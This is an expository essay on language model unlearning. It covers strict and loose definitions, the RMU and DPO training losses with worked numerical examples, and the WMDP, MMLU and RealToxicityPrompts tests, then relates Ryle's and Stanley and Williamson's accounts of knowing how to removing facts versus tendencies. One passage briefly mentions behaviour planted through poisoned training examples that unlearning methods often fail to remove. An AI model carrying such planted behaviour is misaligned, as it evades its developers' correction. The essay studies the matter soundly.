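# Removing dispositions versus removing facts in language model unlearning

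## What unlearning tries to remove, and how it is done

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, something it learned. In language models, the target can be a fact or body of facts, such as the methods for making a dangerous virus, or a way of behaving, such as a readiness to insult people. Privacy was the first motive, because laws in the European Union and California let people demand the erasure of their data. Copyright disputes and the fear of misuse have since become motives too.

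Researchers use many of the same tools to remove facts and behaviours from language models. It is not obvious that they should, because people forget names and dates but don't lose a bad temper by forgetting it. Since Gilbert Ryle in the 1940s, philosophers have argued about whether knowing how to do something is separate from knowing facts or a form of it. The answer may bear on whether removing a behaviour is the same kind of task as removing a fact. However, Ryle and his critics wrote about people, so applying their views to neural networks needs its own argument.

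### What training puts into a model

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

The model is a neural network, a stack of layers made of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes the result on. Training sets the weights in those sums, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The numbers that flow through the layers are called activations, and they differ from text to text. At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point, or an arrow, in a space with that many dimensions.

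Pretraining starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network a passage and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous collection of text. Post-training then uses much smaller collections, such as example answers or people's choices between two answers, to turn the predictor into a usable assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes post-training as selecting the responses developers want from the model's "very wide knowledge and abilities". The paper's example is a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them. Standard training therefore already distinguishes what a model can do from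 what it usually does.

Whether a model "knows" anything is disputed, and most experiments use a minimal definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this definition to a 2019 paper by Petroni and co-workers, in which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues find this too weak, because a model may answer Berlin there but Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". They set out five fuller definitions from philosophy, some of which also require the model to be right about whatever follows from the fact. The minimal definition is a reasonable starting point because it is close to what most tests of unlearning measure, but rewording is a problem for those tests too, since a model that fails one version of a question after unlearning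 may pass another.

### A fact, a capacity and a tendency

That Paris is the capital of France is a fact. In the thin sense, a model has it if it completes the sentence correctly.

Writing recursive code is a capacity, meaning something a model can do when someone asks it to or trains it to try. A recursive function calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem, as when a program computes the factorial of 5 by multiplying 5 by the factorial of 4. Testing for the capacity means requesting functions for unfamiliar problems and running them. The capacity involves some facts, such as that a recursive function needs a case where it stops, but a model might state that rule and still write functions that never stop. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, found a similar gap in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year. It correctly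 completed a list of the order of operations in arithmetic, then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. They wrote that GPT-3 "knows about" the order of operations but sometimes does not "know how" to apply it. Later models do such sums without trouble, so the example is useful only for showing that a model can state a rule and fail to apply it.

A tendency is something a model is apt to do without being asked, such as insulting the user. A model can have the capacity to do something without the tendency to do it, as when a polite assistant can still write insults for the villain of a play. Capacities and tendencies are both dispositions, which are properties shown in what a thing does or would do under given conditions, such as a glass's fragility, which shows when someone drops it. Machine-learning papers usually call capacities "capabilities" and tendencies "propensities".

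Successful unlearning means something different in each case. A model that has lost the fact should fail to name the capital however the question is worded. A model that has lost the capacity should fail to write recursive functions even when the user asks plainly and helps. A model that has lost the tendency should stop insulting people, but the developer may not care whether it can still write an insult on request.

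### Two meanings of the word

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the strict definition. The data to be deleted is the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set yields the same distribution of models as training from scratch on the retain set alone. The definition compares distributions rather than individual models because training is random. Starting weights and data order vary, so two runs on identical data end with different weights.

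Nobody can simply subtract a text from a trained network, because there is no efficient way to measure how the text affected the weights, and every later update depended on the earlier ones. Retraining from scratch without the text meets the definition of unlearning but takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule et al. proposed splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining the models' predictions by majority vote. Deleting a text then requires retraining only one model. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple task, and 1.36 times faster on the harder ImageNet image-recognition task, with a larger loss of accuracy. Even this method is usually impractical for a large language model.

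Much of the work on language models uses "unlearning" more loosely, for any change that stops a model from producing something unwanted. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted models that could not help anyone build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. They collected papers and code on those subjects and trained the model to do badly on such material, without looking for the training documents responsible for what it knew.

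In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "machine unlearning" should mean matching, at least approximately, a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They consider the term a misnomer when it is used for lowering the probability of chosen outputs, scrambling a model's internal activations on a topic, overwriting facts, training the model to refuse, or putting filters around it. They do not object to these aims, but to using one term for aims that carry different guarantees, because readers then cannot tell which guarantee a paper offers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) had already warned against treating the removal of data's influence and the suppression of outputs as interchangeable.

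One problem with the looser targets is that they have no natural boundary. Yoon and his co-authors ask whether a model that is meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone has to decide such cases, whereas the strict definition requires no such decision because the forget set is a list of texts and the retrained model is the standard.

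Their other main point concerns derived capabilities, their term for competences that plausibly come from training on the forget set and extend beyond its examples. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote, and must later unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that collection, and so appear to have forgotten them, while keeping the general improvement in mathematics it gained from the training. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, strict unlearning has to remove it too. The same applies to stylistic habits, and to bad behaviour that someone plants by adding poisoned examples to the data. Yoon and his co-authors cite tests in which existing methods often failed to remove planted behaviour.

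The strict definition has an odd consequence for facts, which the three researchers accept. If one document naming the capital of France is deleted, thousands of others remain, so a model retrained without it still answers "Paris", and a correctly unlearned model should too. The definition protects the right to withdraw data. It also treats facts and dispositions alike, requiring the removal of everything the model learned from the forget set except what it would have learned from other texts anyway. The question of whether removing facts and removing dispositions are different kinds of removal arises mainly under the looser meaning, where the developer specifies a fact or habit to remove and then looks for suitable texts and a training procedure.

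The looser meaning is still common. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) uses "unlearning" for interventions that remove "specific knowledge, capabilities, or behaviors" from a trained model. Yoon et al. would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if writers add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" and tie each one to a stated guarantee.

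### The forget term and the retain term

Most methods that work by further training minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term is low when the model does badly, or at least differently, on the forget set. The retain term is low when the model still does well on the retain set, which here means a sample of ordinary text rather than all the remaining training data. The weight α sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term. If α is near zero, training may wreck the model to make it forget, and if α is very large, the model hardly changes. The right value is hard to guess. When Atil and his co-authors let training adjust α for four models of similar size, it settled at 43, 78, 5.7 and 0.41.

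The simplest forget term, called gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning by reference to a model retrained on the retain set alone. It then gives the loss that methods typically optimise, a forget term plus a weighted retain term. This loss doesn't refer to the retrained model, so experiments are needed to test whether minimising it comes close to exact unlearning.

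Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is the method that Li and his co-authors published with their benchmark, and later papers often use it as a baseline. It works on activations at one chosen layer. Before training, the program draws a random direction *u*, an arrow of length 1, and fixes a scale *c*. The two terms, in the form that Atil and his co-authors give, are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

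$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2$$

Here *M*(*t*) is the activation for token *t*, "frozen" marks an untouched copy of the original model, *R* is the retain set, and the double bars denote distance. Training moves the activations on forget texts towards one arbitrary point and keeps those on retain texts where they were.

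A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so the arbitrary point is (6, 8). Suppose a token from a virology paper originally has the activation (2, −1), and a token from an encyclopedia article has (1, 3). At the start of training, the forget term is (2 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 97 and the retain term is 0.

Training might, for example, end in a cautious solution or a reckless one. In the cautious solution, the virology token reaches (5, 6) and the encyclopedia token moves to (1.5, 3.5), which makes the forget term 5 and the retain term 0.5. In the reckless solution, the virology token reaches (6, 8), for a forget term of 0, but the encyclopedia token moves with it to (2, 5), for a retain term of 5. With α = 10, the totals are 10 for the cautious solution and 50 for the reckless one, so training favours the cautious solution. With α = 0.1, the totals are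 5.05 and 0.5, so training favours the reckless one.

After training, the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless signal whatever the virology paper was about, and the model's answers on the subject become much less accurate. The forget term uses only a set of texts and a random direction, with no specific facts about viruses or correct answers to questions. The same program could be run on a set of insults, so the formula doesn't limit RMU to removing facts.

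Li and his co-authors compute the loss at a single layer and change the weights only in that layer and the two before it. They used Wikipedia text for the retain set because texts closer to the forbidden subjects worked less well, apparently by reteaching the model what it was supposed to forget. With Wikipedia, scores on college biology and college computer science held up, but the choice caused large drops in virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the target.

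### Lowering the probability of unwanted text

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, comes from post-training. Its data are triples: a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y*₊ and a dispreferred reply *y*₋. To make a model less insulting, *y*₋ would be an insult and *y*₊ a civil answer to the same prompt. Rafailov and his co-authors minimise the average over all triples of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

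where π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy gives it, β controls how strongly the frozen copy anchors the result, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. In words, the loss falls when the civil reply becomes more probable than it used to be, relative to the insult.

This example uses β = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Before training, both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the civil reply and halves that of the insult, the bracket becomes log 4, σ of it is 0.8, and the loss drops to about 0.22. Cutting the insult's probability to a quarter and leaving the civil reply's unchanged would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. The training steps also shrink as the model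 comes to favour the civil reply, so training can make the insult rare but doesn't drive its probability to zero.

The RMU loss depends on activations at a chosen layer, whereas the DPO loss depends only on output probabilities. DPO can therefore lower its loss through any internal change that produces the right probabilities, including one that bypasses the components that generate insults without removing them.

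DPO can also be applied to facts. The preferred reply can be "I don't know" and the dispreferred one the true answer. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) covers this use and a variant, negative preference optimization, that drops the preferred reply and only makes the unwanted answer less likely. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses both DPO and RMU as baselines for removing toxicity. Both methods can therefore be applied to either kind of target, though this leaves open how well each works on the other's usual target.

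### What the tests measure

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics closely related to it, because publishing the dangerous material itself would defeat the purpose. Li and his co-authors think a low score is good evidence that a model could not help much with an attack, but they do not take a high score as proof that it could. Some of the cybersecurity questions test whether a model can reason about program code, which is closer to a capacity than to a fact. Yoon and his co-authors class WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability, because it involves no retrained model for comparison.

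MMLU, the test that Hendrycks and his co-authors built in 2020, has about 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, so chance is again 25%. In unlearning experiments, researchers mostly use it to check for damage. The WMDP score should fall towards 25% while the MMLU score stays the same. Chance is a useful floor for both tests. A model that scored 5% on WMDP would not have forgotten more than one that scored 25%, because it would need some trace of the right answers to avoid them so reliably. Atil and his co-authors rescale MMLU scores to set chance at zero, so 58% becomes 0.44.

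The usual test for tendencies is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It splits 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and has models continue each first half 25 times. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scores each continuation for the probability that it is rude or disrespectful. The test reports the average of each prompt's highest score and the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation, meaning a score of 0.5 or more. It has no chance level, since no amount of toxicity corresponds to guessing. The classifier also has known faults, such as overrating the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

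GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the harmless prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. Further pretraining on non-toxic text reduced these figures to 23% and 59%. Gehman and his co-authors asked whether more training of this kind can ever make a model fully "forget" the toxic text in its pretraining data. They suspected that the model may have memorised some of that text, or that toxic examples affect it more strongly than others and so are harder to unlearn.

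## Ryle's view: knowing how is not knowing facts

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle set out his case in a November 1945 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, published as *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), and expanded it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He opposed a doctrine he called the intellectualist legend, which holds that an act is intelligent because the agent first silently considers a rule or fact about what to do. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself and then cooks. Ryle thought that the cooking is itself an exercise of intelligence, whether or not any silent recital comes first.

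### The player who knows every maxim

Suppose a strong chess player teaches a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent accepts and memorises them all, but he may still play badly. Ryle concluded that learning truths, no matter which ones, is not enough to make the weak player a good one.

A defender of the legend can answer that the weak player has only memorized the maxims, and would play well if he thought about them seriously during the game. Ryle replied that a weak player would seldom think of the right maxim at the right moment. Even if he happened to think of it, he might not see that it fitted the position, or know how to carry it out. A further maxim about when to use the first would not help, because he would apply that one badly too.

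Ryle took a parallel case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that as well and still can't draw the conclusion. More statements won't help him, because he lacks the ability to infer one statement from others.

People can also have the skill without the rules. They argued soundly before Aristotle wrote down the principles of valid argument, and witty people usually can't state the rules for making their jokes. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle describes a boy who learns chess by watching games and noticing which of his own moves the other players reject. If he makes permitted moves and objects to forbidden ones, he knows how to play, even if he can't state any of the rules. GPT-3 was more like the weak player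 with his maxims, because it stated the order of operations and then misapplied it.

### The regress

Ryle also gave a general argument that knowing how cannot consist of knowing facts. The version below is close to one of the reconstructions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

1. Whoever does something intelligently uses knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact or rule.
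3. To use knowledge of a fact or rule, one must first consider it.
4. Considering a fact or rule is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly, and only intelligent considering can make the resulting act intelligent.

One of Ryle's examples is a hero who swims out to save a drowning man. If he acts intelligently, he uses his knowledge of how to act in an emergency (premise 1). That knowledge is knowledge of a rule, such as that one should help people in danger (premise 2), so he has to consider the rule before he jumps in (premise 3). But he knows thousands of rules, and Ryle asks why he doesn't think of a cooking recipe instead, which would be silly. He must therefore pick the rule intelligently (premise 4), so premise 1 also applies to the picking. He needs to know how to pick rules, which means knowing another rule that he must consider first, and so on without end, so he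 could never jump in.

Since people do act intelligently, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second. In the 1945 address he compared the legend to an economy in which all money is borrowed. If nobody had any money to begin with, nobody could lend any. Similarly, if every act had to get its intelligence from an earlier one, no act could be intelligent.

### Acting on a fact without considering it

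The standard reply rejects premise 3. In 1975 Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room may turn the knob and push the door automatically, acting on her knowledge that this will open it without putting that knowledge into words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson followed Ginet in 2001 in defending the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. They also restricted premise 1 to things people do on purpose. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light may notice that it is red without setting out to think about it, so noticing it doesn't require further knowledge of how to do so.

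Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, blames the view that knowing how is not knowing facts on a false picture of factual knowledge as contemplative by nature and not directly involved in action. He also denies that automatic action is unique to knowing how. In his example, which *Skill* quotes, a baseball player catches a fly ball automatically and raises his mitt at the right moment just as automatically. If being automatic shows that his knowledge of how to catch is not factual, it shows the same about his knowledge of when to raise the mitt.

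Several philosophers have tried to restate the regress without premise 3. In one version, a person who uses a piece of knowledge must know how to use it, even if she never stops to consider it. Stanley answers that the same demand would apply to using knowledge how, so Ryle would face a regress too. Brian Weatherson's 2017 version covers acts that are intelligent without being deliberate, such as remembering to check a car's blind spot when reversing. Using the right fact at the right moment seems to be such an act, and so to need knowledge how of its own. An intellectualist can reply that checking the blind spot may be evidence of knowledge how without being guided by it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that ending the regress with automatic mechanisms leaves the intellectualist without an adequate account of skilled action.

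Ryle's original argument therefore shows only that premises 2 and 3 can't both be true. A skilled person doesn't consult an instruction before every move, but her factual knowledge may still guide her moves directly. *Know-How and Propositional Knowledge* agrees with Stanley that the usual form of the argument attacks a straw man. The example of the weak chess player is harder to dismiss. It shows that accepting a rule and being able to recite it are not enough for applying it, so intellectualists have to say what else is needed. Stanley and Williamson answer that the player must also know the fact in a practical way.

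Julia Tanney thinks that much of this exchange misreads Ryle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), she argues that he used both phrases in a technical sense. "Knowing that" meant considering maxims in order to guide one's actions, and "knowing how" meant being able to act intelligently without doing so. On her reading, he was not comparing two kinds of mental state. She adds that if an inner state has to operate "appropriately" to produce intelligent action, then the word "appropriately" already includes the success that the state was supposed to explain. This is a reasonable objection to intellectualism as an explanation of intelligence, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that people who know how to do something know certain facts about doing it.

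### Habits and intelligent capacities

Ryle held that knowing how is a disposition, but he distinguished it from other dispositions, such as brittleness and the habit of smoking. In *The Concept of Mind*, an army recruit learns to slope arms, which means resting his rifle on his shoulder, by repeating the same motions until they are automatic. Each performance is a copy of the last. Learning to read maps requires criticism and example, not just repetition, and what the recruit learns from one map changes how he reads the next. Ryle called the first process drill and the second training, and said that drill produces habits while training produces intelligent capacities.

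He also distinguished dispositions by how many ways they show. A single-track disposition, such as a smoker's habit of filling and lighting his pipe, shows in nearly the same way every time. Other dispositions, often called many-track, show in indefinitely many ways. A hard object, for example, resists bending, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Ryle remarks that Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in a thousand different situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because no standard reaction would have expressed it.

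Knowing how is many-track, meaning that it shows in many kinds of behaviour, so no single performance proves it. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye may have been lucky. To find out, one can change the range, wait for the wind to pick up, see whether his next shots land closer to the centre, and listen to the advice he gives his neighbour.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, argues that Ryle's contrast between skills and habits breaks down because Ryle conflated two senses of acting automatically. We sometimes use the phrase to explain how a person succeeds without paying attention, as when a pianist plays a familiar scale, and sometimes to explain why something goes wrong, as when a man on holiday finds himself driving towards his office. This objection makes attention a poor way to tell habits from skills. It is less effective against the contrast between single-track and many-track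 dispositions, which depends on how a disposition shows itself, not on attention.

### Knowing and believing

Later in the book, Ryle separates capacities from tendencies. Saying that something can happen means, roughly, that one can't be sure it won't. Saying that it tends to happen means that it is likely. A dog that tends to howl at the moon must be able to howl at it, but a dog that can howl may hardly ever do so. Ryle notes that people call someone who pretends to have a skill a charlatan, and someone who pretends to have motives or habits a hypocrite.

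The distinction between tendencies and capacities is separate from the one between single-track and many-track dispositions. A tendency can be single-track, like smoking a pipe, or many-track, like greed, which shows in all sorts of ways. Knowing French is a many-track capacity.

Ryle counted "know" as a capacity verb and "believe" as a tendency verb. To know something is to be equipped to get it right. Beliefs are more like habits or loyalties. They can be obstinate or contagious, and people slip into them and give them up. We ask how a person knows something, but why she believes it. A skater who believes that the ice is thin keeps to the edge, warns the others and imagines accidents. Ryle adds that a skater who knows it is thin will do much the same only if he also cares whether it is, so knowledge alone doesn't determine what he will do.

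Knowing a fact is therefore a disposition too, and a many-track one. In the 1945 address, Ryle imagines that he once found out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it as part of a list. But when someone tells him how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't work out how far it is from Oxford, and he can't correct other people's wrong estimates. Ryle thinks we would then say that he no longer knows the distance, although he can recite it. He called being able only to recite a fact "museum-possession" and being able to use it "workshop-possession".

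### Removing a fact and removing a habit

Ryle did not apply his distinctions to unlearning, so doing so here is an inference. His regress argument is of little use for this. A language model's weights act directly on its activations, and the network doesn't have to consult a written rule before each token, so premise 3 is false of it. A model that writes out its reasoning does produce sentences to work from, but it still has to apply them, which Carroll's pupil could not do. None of this is a reason to expect facts and skills to have different mechanisms in a network.

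Ryle's classification of dispositions carries over to models more easily, because he used dispositional words for crystals and atoms as well as for people. He was stricter with "intelligent", which he did not apply to a well-regulated clock or a performing seal. He also distinguished habits from skills by how people acquire them, and this distinction does not carry over. Pretraining looks like drill, since the same procedure runs on every passage, yet it contributes to models that can write working functions for unfamiliar problems. To tell what kind of disposition a model has, one has to vary the conditions, as with the marksman.

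By these standards, toxicity is a tendency. A model that insults users is not getting anything right, and although writing a cutting insult may take skill, the readiness to produce one unprompted is not a skill. Toxicity also takes many forms, including slurs, sarcasm and contempt presented as advice, so a developer who trains away the slurs may leave the others in place.

*RealToxicityPrompts* is an imperfect measure of such a tendency, because one of its two main figures counts every prompt that produces at least one toxic continuation. A model that insults someone once in 25 attempts can produce insults, but it is unlikely to do so on any given attempt. The proportion of all continuations that are toxic would be closer to what Ryle meant by a tendency.

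In his 1945 address, however, Ryle speaks of knowing how to behave and says that correct behaviour exhibits it, just as good dishes exhibit knowing how to cook. If so, an insulting model might not know how to behave, and making it civil would mean teaching it something instead of removing something. This could be true of a weak model that can't tell a rude answer from a polite one, but it is less plausible for a model that answers most people politely and insults a few, because someone can know how to behave at a funeral and still behave badly out of spite.

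For Ryle, therefore, the important distinction is between capacities and tendencies, not between dispositions and stored facts. Knowing a fact and knowing how to do something are both capacities, while rudeness is a tendency. Ordinary speech fits this distinction. People speak of giving up bad habits, but Ryle points out that they speak of forgetting how to tie a reef knot just as they speak of forgetting the German for "knife".

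Ryle's distinction between capacities and tendencies supports separate standards for successful unlearning. A model that has lost a capacity should fail when asked to exercise it, but a tendency counts as removed if the behavior is rare. A tendency may depend very little on what a person accepts. For example, Ryle reports that he often persuaded himself to smoke less while he was filling and lighting his pipe.

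Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing facts doesn't imply that dispositions and facts need different methods of removal. He held that ascribing a disposition to something licenses predictions about what it would do, and doesn't report a hidden process inside it. His account is therefore compatible with a network whether or not its facts and tendencies depend on the same weights. If experiments showed that a method works better on one kind of target, the result would fit his distinction, but he gives no reason to predict it.

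### What deleting a fact would have to change

Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, describes a reading of Ryle by John Hyman and Michael Kremer, on which knowing a fact is the capacity to act, think or feel in the light of that fact. This is meant to be a single capacity to do whatever one does in a particular way, with the fact as one's reason, rather than a bundle of separate capacities.

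An example from Jennifer Hornsby shows how demanding this is. Edmund's friend wants to keep him away from the middle of a pond, so he tells Edmund that the ice there is thin, without knowing whether it is. It happens to be thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he believes that the ice is thin, but the fact that it is thin is not his reason, since he doesn't know it. His true belief has led him to do the right thing, but he still lacks the capacity Ryle had in mind.

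On this reading, deleting the fact that Paris is the capital of France means it no longer guides anything the model does. The model should fail the direct question, miss the mistake in a story that moves the French capital to Lyon, and have no reason to send a traveller to Paris when he needs an embassy in the French capital. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for the capital, but plans the traveller's trip correctly, is the reverse of Ryle with his list of distances. It has lost museum-possession of the fact, which is what multiple-choice tests mostly measure, but kept workshop-possession.

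This makes deletion a large task with no clear boundary. In the Eiffel Tower example from Yoon and his co-authors, a model that still says the tower is in the capital of France, and also places it in Paris, has what it needs to work out the answer. But being able to work something out differs from already knowing it. Longworth makes a similar point about someone indoors who could find out that it is raining by glancing through the window but doesn't yet know it. A model that answers "Paris" when asked about the Eiffel Tower may have rediscovered the fact instead of keeping it, and it would be hard to tell which from its answers alone.

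The main rival view in Longworth's chapter is that of John Cook Wilson, an earlier Oxford philosopher. He held that knowing a fact is the capacity to bring it to mind, and that acting on it takes further capacities, which people who know things normally also have. Longworth illustrates this with a comparison from Aristotle. Sight is only the ability to see, but someone who can see can also steer by what she sees. If Cook Wilson was right, deletion has a narrower target, the model's ability to bring up the fact. Its other abilities can stay as they are, because without the fact they have nothing to work on. However, Cook Wilson meant conscious awareness, and replacing that with a pattern of activations considerably changes his theory.

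Longworth does not choose between the two views, and he finds no argument in Ryle that favours Ryle's own. The practical difference between them may be smaller than it looks, because a capacity that shows in many ways can still have a single basis. The many effects of hardness, for example, all come from how a solid's atoms are bonded. One change to the weights might therefore end every use of a fact, even if Ryle was right about what knowing it consists in.

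On either view, failing to answer is not enough to show that a model has lost the fact. People often know things they can't recall at the moment, and Longworth treats this as a different kind of ignorance from not knowing them at all. A model may be in the same condition if it fails a question about France and then answers it after an unrelated hint.

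## Stanley and Williamson's view: knowing how is knowing facts

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson published *Knowing How*, which reopened the argument with Ryle. They defend intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, says that they started the current debate and that philosophers have contested both their method and their reading of Ryle. Their main argument starts from English grammar rather than from how skilled people think or move.

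### The argument from grammar

"Marie knows how to play the piano" has the same structure as "Marie knows where to find an Italian newspaper" and "Marie knows what to do in an emergency." The first sentence may look like a report of a special kind of knowledge, but knowing where to find a newspaper seems to be ordinary knowledge of a fact, for instance that the kiosk at the station sells one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument as follows. Linguists usually treat "where to find an Italian newspaper" as a question embedded in a longer sentence, and "how to play the piano" appears to be one too. On the standard account, "she knows" followed by an embedded question is true if she knows a proposition that answers the question. So Marie knows how to play the piano if she knows a proposition that answers the question of how to play it.

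The question "how to play" can mean how one ought to play or how one could play, and it can concern people in general or Marie herself. Here it means how Marie herself could play. She doesn't need to know every way to play, since a cook with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. The first half of Stanley and Williamson's analysis is therefore that there is some way *w* such that Marie knows that *w* is a way for her to play the piano.

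Some other languages are hard to reconcile with this. The French for "Marie knows how to swim" is "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no question word. Stanley answers that the sentence contains an unspoken question. Russian is harder to explain, because it has a verb for knowing how that never takes a question or a "that" clause. Russian speakers can also say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano (using the ordinary verb for "know") but doesn't know how to play it (using the special verb). An intellectualist can say that the first half concerns how people in general play and the second how John himself could. That makes the theory consistent with Russian, but the support for it comes from the fact that "knows how to" is the correct English translation, not from the Russian sentences themselves.

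Tanney's complaint that the debate misreads Ryle also applies to this argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes her puppy Rasteau, who has learned to sit on command. He knows how to sit when she tells him to, and he knows that he should sit when she tells him to. She thinks the two sentences mean the same thing in that setting and neither names a state inside the dog, so studying them could not reveal the nature of any such state. She concludes that evidence about everyday use also has no bearing on Ryle's technical sense of "knowing how" and "knowing that". Small, in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, also accuses Stanley, among others, of misunderstanding Ryle, who on this reading mainly wanted to explain action, not sort kinds of knowledge.

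Tanney and Small may well be right about Ryle, in which case *Knowing How* attacks a position he didn't quite hold. But whether the paper's own claim is true matters more for unlearning.

### One fact, known in two ways

The first half of the analysis is too weak by itself. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for him to swim, but he still doesn't know how to swim. Ryle's weak chess player, who knows many maxims but plays badly, has the same problem.

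Stanley and Williamson therefore add the condition that the person must know the proposition under a practical mode of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and it can greatly affect what people do. For example, a man might see in a mirror that somebody's coat is on fire and not recognise himself. He has a true belief about his own coat, but he starts beating out the flames only when he thinks of it as his.

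Suppose Hannah rides a bicycle every day, and Peter has never ridden one but has read about the physics. Let *w* be a way of riding in which the rider keeps her balance by steering in the direction she is falling.

1. *w* is a way for Hannah to ride a bicycle. It is also a way for Peter to ride one, in the sense that he is healthy and could learn it.
2. Peter knows that *w* is a way for him to ride, because he read it in a book. Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride, though she may never have noticed which way she steers. She could show it by getting on and saying "like this".
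3. Hannah thinks of *w* practically, and Peter thinks of it only through a description.

On this analysis, Hannah knows how to ride and Peter doesn't, because they think of *w* in different ways, though Peter knows plenty of facts about it.

In his 2011 book, Stanley considered doing without practical modes. "A way you could swim" may mean a way you could swim after lessons, or a way you could swim in your present physical state, and perhaps knowing how requires only knowing a fact of the second sort. Peter and the beginner at the pool would then simply not know the right fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample due to Ephraim Glick. Mary is an excellent swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, while her body stays the same. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she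 would still drown if she tried.

So intellectualists seem to need practical modes, but Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that these don't solve the problem either. Critics have long found the notion obscure, and some suspect that it is just ability under another name. If thinking of *w* practically just means being able to do *w*, then the ability explains the knowing how, and the proposition adds nothing. *Troubles with intellectualism* presses this point, arguing that when Stanley and Williamson introduced the practical mode to link knowing how to action, they accepted, at least implicitly, that being in a position to make correct judgements is not enough.

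Carlotta Pavese has given the fullest reply, comparing a practical mode to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a given system can already perform and specifies how to combine them. For example, "the number of orders in which five people can queue" picks out the factorial of 5, but a simple calculator can do nothing with that description. "Multiply 5 by 4, then by 3, then by 2" picks out the same number in steps the calculator can execute. Someone who represents a task in the second way can perform it, because she can perform each part. Pavese thus accepts that practical knowledge brings ability with it, and she explains that ability by how the person represents the task.

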